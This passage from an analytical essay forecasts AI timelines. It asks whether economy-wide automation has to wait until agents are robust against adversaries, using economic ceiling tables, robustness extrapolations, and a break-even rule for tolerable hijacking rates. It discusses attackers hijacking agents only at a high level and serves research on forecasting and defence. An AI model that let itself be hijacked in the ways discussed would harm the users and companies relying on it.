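*s*^(−1/(1−σ))

times the original output. If half the tasks stay human, the maximum at σ = 0.5 is only 4.

The economy would be very different at either ceiling. If output doubled every 2.5 years, the pace that Cotra calls transformative, the economy would become four times as large in five years and 25 times as large in almost 12. Growth would have to slow well before the economy reached either ceiling, because reaching it would take unlimited output from the automated tasks. If AI multiplied that output by ten, an economy where humans still do 20% of tasks would become 8.3 times as large. If AI multiplied it by 100, the economy would become about 21 times as large.

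The maximum is extremely sensitive to σ.

| Share of tasks left to people | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 32 |
| 20% | 5 | 25 | 3,125 |
| 10% | 10 | 100 | 100,000 |

At σ = 0, the economy needs every task in fixed proportions, and the only gain comes from moving workers to the tasks that remain. At σ = 0.8, something other than human labour, such as energy or land, would limit the economy long before it reached the huge numbers shown, so they aren't forecasts. At σ = 1 or above, the human tasks impose no ceiling. Nobody knows the right value of σ for an economy in which AI does most of the work, and past data may be a poor guide to it.

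The model also assumes that any worker can do any remaining task, which makes the ceiling too high. A warehouse worker can't become a fraud investigator in a week, and if many people never make the move, there will be less labour for the tasks that limit output. The model also leaves out new kinds of work. If agents attract more crime, the economy will need more people to prevent it, and the share of work done by humans could grow.

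The model also assumes that each task is either fully automated or done entirely by people who are no more productive than before, which makes the ceiling too low. A loan officer, for example, could let AI do everything except judge the suspicious applications. If such help lets people do three times as much exposed work per hour, the ceiling for *s* = 0.2 and σ = 0.5 rises from 25 to 75. The invoice clerk who reviews 50 payments out of 1,000 becomes more than three times as productive.

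So companies could leave a fair amount of exposed work to people and still change the economy enormously, provided that AI helps with that work and it isn't close to half of all paid work. Negotiation, lending decisions and security probably make up much less than half. But almost every office job involves email and purchasing, and if companies can't trust agents with either, the share left to people could be large.

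## What each answer implies for timelines

If transformative AI doesn't require adversarial robustness, it arrives as soon as AI is capable enough to transform the world. If all of the transformation requires robustness, it arrives only once AI is also robust enough for people to trust it with work exposed to adversaries. If only exposed work requires robustness, AI automates research as soon as it is capable enough, but doesn't automate the wider economy until it is also robust enough. Automated research may bring that robustness sooner.

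Suppose C is 2030 and R would be 2040 at today's pace of research. (These dates only illustrate the arithmetic.) If nothing needs robustness, both kinds of automation arrive in 2030, and if everything does, both arrive in 2040. If only exposed work needs it, research automation arrives in 2030 with ten years of robustness research still to do. With research going *s* times faster from then on, the new date is

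*R*′ = *C* + (*R* − *C*)/*s*

| Speed of research after 2030 | Time to finish ten years of work | Economy-wide automation |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 10 years | 2040 |
| 2 times faster | 5 years | 2035 |
| 5 times faster | 2 years | 2032 |
| 20 times faster | 6 months | Mid-2030 |

Speeding up robustness research fivefold saves eight years, but speeding it up twentyfold saves only another year and a half. So a forecaster mainly needs to know whether the research would speed up a lot or hardly at all.

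Attackers can use automated research too. Suppose defenders advance three steps a year and attackers undo two, for a net gain of one, and defenders need ten more steps after 2030. Research automation then lets defenders advance 15 steps a year. If attackers also gain 12 steps a year, they undo 14, the net gain is still one, and R stays at 2040. If attackers instead become five times faster, as defenders did, they undo ten, the net gain is five, and R is still 2032. If attackers undo 15 or more, defenders never complete the ten steps.

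### How much faster robustness research might go

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR spent eleven weeks examining internal data at Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026), a forecast from the AI Futures Project, infers that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast.

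With *s* at 1.7, R would move from 2040 to late 2035. But 1.7 is an estimate for people working with AI assistants, and *s* should be higher once AI does most of the research. The estimate is also shaky. METR warned that its index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the improvement, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

If the acceleration is real and extends to robustness research, it will also speed up that research before 2030. At the start of 2027, 13 years of work would remain at the old pace. Three years at 1.7 times that pace would complete 5.1 years' worth, and the remaining 7.9 would take about 19 months at five times the old pace, so R would fall in the second half of 2031. This calculation works only if the 2040 estimate assumed the old pace. If the forecaster had already allowed for faster research, it counts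 the speed-up twice.

Robustness research may also speed up less than other AI research, because it is hard to tell whether a defence works. A program can usually check whether an attack succeeded, but a defence that survives every test may still fail against an attack nobody has tried. AI is currently better at work that a program can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful. Robustness research depends on good evaluations. Automation might therefore help attackers first, although defenders can train their models on the attacks it finds, as OpenAI does with GPT-Red.

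### FAR AI's probabilities

In March 2023, FAR AI's researchers gave subjective probabilities in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*. They put a 20% chance on somebody solving adversarial robustness before transformative AI, 45% on somebody solving it afterwards and 35% on nobody ever solving it.

Under the lenient definition, which rules out only catastrophic exploits, adversarial robustness would count as solved even if attackers could temporarily divert most of a system's resources, as long as the harm wasn't permanent and the attackers eventually ran out of exploits. A bank might not be able to rely on AI until long after that definition was met.

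They hoped an early solution would come from either an unexpected breakthrough or gradual progress alongside capability. They thought a later solution was more likely, because the field had made limited progress in a decade and transformative AI would bring far more resources. Once a large part of the world economy depended on vulnerable systems, spending on robustness could match everything the world now spends on information security, or even a country's defence budget. Automated research would also make each advance cheaper.

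The case for "never" is that better machine learning helps attackers as well as defenders. The systems of 2040 would probably resist attacks from 2020, but they might well fall to attacks invented in between. FAR AI's researchers do think perfect robustness is possible in narrow settings such as tic-tac-toe, and that in poker it might be possible to limit how badly an opponent can exploit a program. For more open-ended work, they suggest that a system might detect exploitation and learn to resist it during use, but attackers could then influence what the system learns.

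People who argue that defenders can eventually win cite cryptography as their main example. For centuries, people broke one cipher after another, including on both sides of the Second World War. The Data Encryption Standard, introduced in 1975, lasted until 1999 and fell largely because its keys were too short. The Advanced Encryption Standard replaced it in 2001 and, as far as anyone knows, is still secure in practice. So a long run of broken defences doesn't prove that every future defence will fail.

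The analogy with cryptography has weaknesses, though. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker may have to try and adds almost no work for the user. The older standard used 56-bit keys and the newer one uses at least 128, which multiplies the number of keys by at least 2^72, or about 5 × 10^21. Nobody has found a way to make neural networks so much harder to attack with so little extra work. In the scaling experiments on language models, doubling the compute spent on adversarial training less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. People also agree on what it means to break a cipher, while an agent that changes its plans after reading an email may have learned something useful or been tricked. Systems like CaMeL come closer to cryptography, but only by restricting what the agent can do.

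All three probabilities are based on the assumption that transformative AI doesn't require robustness. If it did, nobody could solve robustness "after transformative AI", because transformative AI couldn't come first. Someone who believes it does would have to read the 20% and the 45% together as a 65% chance that transformative AI arrives at all, and the 35% as the chance that it never does. Even 65% would be too high, because much of the reason to expect a later solution is that transformative AI would help find it.

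If only exposed work needs robustness, the probabilities apply more directly. There is a 20% chance that economy-wide automation doesn't have to wait for a solution, a 45% chance that it waits for one that automated research may speed up, and a 35% chance that exposed work stays with people or with tightly restricted agents. In that last case, the economy could still grow several times over if the exposed share is small. If transformative AI arrives while still exploitable, the chance that a solution follows is 45 in 80, or 56%.

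Adam Gleave, who co-wrote the essay, later said that if robustness can be solved in practice, he expects transformative AI systems eventually to improve themselves until they are robust. The 35% is roughly the chance that it can't be solved, in which case his prediction doesn't apply. Even if it can be, "eventually" could mean any length of time. Systems that can make themselves more robust can also look for weaknesses in other systems, so the wait depends on how much faster defence improves than attack.

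### Putting a date on R

To estimate R, a forecaster has to choose a measure of robustness and a score that would be enough. The measure with the longest record is accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs in ten categories. The attacker may shift each pixel by up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale. The best classifiers get almost every unaltered image right. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best accuracy under attack rose from 44% to 71% in six years, or 4.5 percentage points a year. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports reaching 74%.

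If 70% is enough, R was 2023. A more natural threshold is human performance, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%. People don't reach 100% because the attack changes some images so much that the original label no longer fits. If robust accuracy keeps rising from 74% at 4.5 points a year, it will reach 90% in about 2028.

Extrapolating from computing power gives a much later date. Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues trained 320 models and fitted the curve

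accuracy = *k* × (compute)^0.01

where *k* is a constant. Ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 1.023, which would raise 71% to less than 73%. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching people would take about 10^30 calculations even with unlimited training images, roughly a billion times what their best model used. If researchers quadrupled the compute every year, they would get there in about 15 years, or 2039. At a threshold of 99%, the answer would be never, because the predicted curve levels off near 90%.

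Estimates of R from one benchmark can be 2023, 2028, 2039 or never, depending on the threshold and the method of extrapolation. The straight-line extrapolation leaves out the predicted plateau, and the compute estimate leaves out better training methods, which Bartoldson and colleagues consider necessary. The benchmark also uses tiny photographs, so it is a poor guide to whether an agent can be trusted with email.

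A more relevant measure for a company is how often adaptive attackers hijack its agents. It can get the threshold from the break-even rule. If automating a task is worth $2, one task in 20 comes under attack and a successful attack costs $5,000, the company can tolerate a success rate of up to 0.8%. Let *q* be today's rate, *q*\* the tolerable rate and *h* the time it takes for the rate to halve. The wait is then

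*h* × log₂(*q*/*q*\*)

If attackers succeed 4% of the time now and the rate halves every year, the company will be able to use the agent in a little over two years. If a successful attack costs $500,000 instead, the tolerable rate is 0.008% and the wait is nine years. So R comes sooner for some kinds of exposed work than for others, and handling small refunds might be safe enough years before approving large loans. The waits will be longer if attacks become more common.

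Forecasts of robustness have a short and discouraging record. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt's machine learning research group started a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best scores that would be reached on four benchmarks by 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| Specialised knowledge (MMLU) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
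| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 under attack | 70.4% | 66.6% |

Robustness was the only benchmark on which progress fell short of the forecast. Researchers did not pass 70.4% until 2023. Capability forecasts have continued to be too low. In *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reviewed predictions about the previous 18 months and found that most people had expected slower progress than there was. Superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) and the general public were the furthest off.

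If both errors persist, C will come earlier than forecasters expect and R later, so the gap between them will be wider. But the evidence about R comes from one year of results on one image benchmark. On Anthropic's own tests, hijacking rates fell roughly tenfold from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5, a much faster improvement than any in the CIFAR-10 record.

### What published forecasts measure

Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, assuming nobody deliberately slows down. They mean roughly that a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

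Forecasts by C. Lifland and colleagues extrapolate trends such as AI's judgement about which experiments to run, how much faster staff say they work with AI, and the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles. None of these trends measures how AI performs against someone trying to make it fail. The project's August forecast, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), relied on METR's time horizons, the speed-up in coding and the revenue of the leading AI company. It doesn't mention adversarial robustness.

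Hostile outsiders appear in both forecasts as a threat to the laboratories' security. In August the forecasters judged that Anthropic and OpenAI weren't yet secure against criminal syndicates and insiders. In November they warned that China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman researcher. They don't ask whether outsiders could fool the AI while it works, although Lifland used to do research on AI robustness, according to his and Kokotajlo's introduction to the scenario *AI 2027*.

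Timeline forecasts for coding and research can reasonably leave out adversarial robustness. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines an "automated coder" as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Agents could meet that definition even if outsiders can sometimes hijack them.

Adversarial robustness matters more for white-collar work as a whole. Lifland and colleagues define the AI that could automate this work as better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. Read strictly, that includes spotting a forged invoice and refusing a manipulative customer, so such AI would be at least as hard to fool as an expert. But trends in coding and research are weak evidence of when AI will meet that part of the definition. Even if AI did meet it, every copy could still fail at once.

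METR's time horizons have a similar limitation, because a task can take a skilled person a long time without involving an opponent. METR published an update in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America, it added longer and more open-ended tasks, such as designing evaluations and scoring philosophical arguments. Those two tasks require judgement, but neither involves anyone trying to deceive the model.

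The Forecasting Research Institute held a large tournament on existential risks in 2022. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the subjects of the 38 questions, out of 172, that now have answers. The AI questions among them cover benchmarks and other indicators of progress. Accuracy on such questions is mostly evidence about how well people forecast C.

The main public disagreements are also about C. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that forecasts based on benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do in real research, because benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can score. He points out that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete reliably grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than those forecasts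 implied. If he is right, C will come later than the AI Futures Project expects, but R could still come before or after C.

### Counting the gap only once

Someone who adds a delay to a forecast because it seems too optimistic about robustness can easily count the same evidence twice.

Suppose a forecaster starts with C at 2030, then reads about the Go program that loses to amateurs. She concludes that present AI lacks some understanding that transformative work needs, and moves C to 2035. She then adds ten years for making the AI hard to exploit and arrives at 2045, a date her evidence doesn't support. If exploitability is a symptom of missing understanding, the understanding that arrives in 2035 should bring robustness with it, so her forecast should be 2035. If robustness is a separate problem, the Go games are no reason to move C from 2030, and with R at 2040, economy-wide automation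 comes in 2040 at the latest. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, the average is 2037 or 2038.

Work on robustness and work on capability go on at the same time, so a forecaster should take the later of the two expected completion dates. Adding the two waits together assumes that robustness work starts only when capability work ends.

Uncertainty about the dates can add delay. Suppose the capability date C and the robustness date R are each equally likely to be 2030 or 2040, so each averages 2035. If they are independent, at least one of them is 2040 three times out of four, and the later date averages 2037.5. If the same advances drive both, so that they always arrive together, the average stays at 2035. Forecasters who think capability brings robustness should therefore expect less delay than those who treat the two as unrelated.

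Some forecasts already include part of the gap. If the risk of attack discourages customers from using agents, AI companies earn less, and a forecast that extrapolates revenue gives a later date. The same goes for forecasts based on the speed-up in coding. Brendan Halstead, who contributed to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, suggests that "epistemics and alignment" could hold back automated coding. He adds that these problems should already have lowered the measured speed-up, but that the trend could slow if epistemics and alignment improve more slowly than technical skill. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should add a delay for poor robustness only if exploitability will hold AI back more in future than it does in the data behind the forecast.

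### Early signs

A rise in the share of research tasks that AI completes without help is an early sign of C. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours on their own in October 2026, up from 23% in March, according to TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimated share rose from 13% to 35%. The remaining problems include poor research judgement, unreliable results and low-quality software, all of which occur without an attacker. This is some evidence against the view that research automation has to wait for adversarial robustness.

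To tell whether work that exposes AI agents to attackers has to wait for adversarial robustness, one would need to know whether companies stop requiring human approval for payments and contracts before or after hijacking rates fall. Insurance prices would also help, since an insurer that charges little to cover an agent's mistakes must expect small losses.

The table uses the same illustrative dates as before, 2030 for C and 2040 for R, and leaves out the time companies need to reorganise. In the last row, C moves to 2035 because understanding is missing.

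| Answer | Research automation | Economy-wide automation | What people would probably see first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation doesn't need robustness | 2030 | 2030 | Companies let agents make payments unsupervised while attackers still hijack some of them, and absorb the losses |
| All of it needs robustness | 2040 | 2040 | Agents do well on research tests, but laboratories keep people checking each step for fear of attacks |
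| Only exposed work needs it, and research becomes five times faster | 2030 | 2032 | Research needs less and less human help while payments still need approval, then hijacking rates fall quickly even against new attacks |
| Only exposed work needs it, and attackers gain as much as defenders | 2030 | 2040 | Automated research produces many new defences, but attackers break them as fast as before |
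| Exploitability is a symptom of missing understanding | 2035 | 2035 | Agents become harder to hijack and better at unfamiliar problems at the same time |
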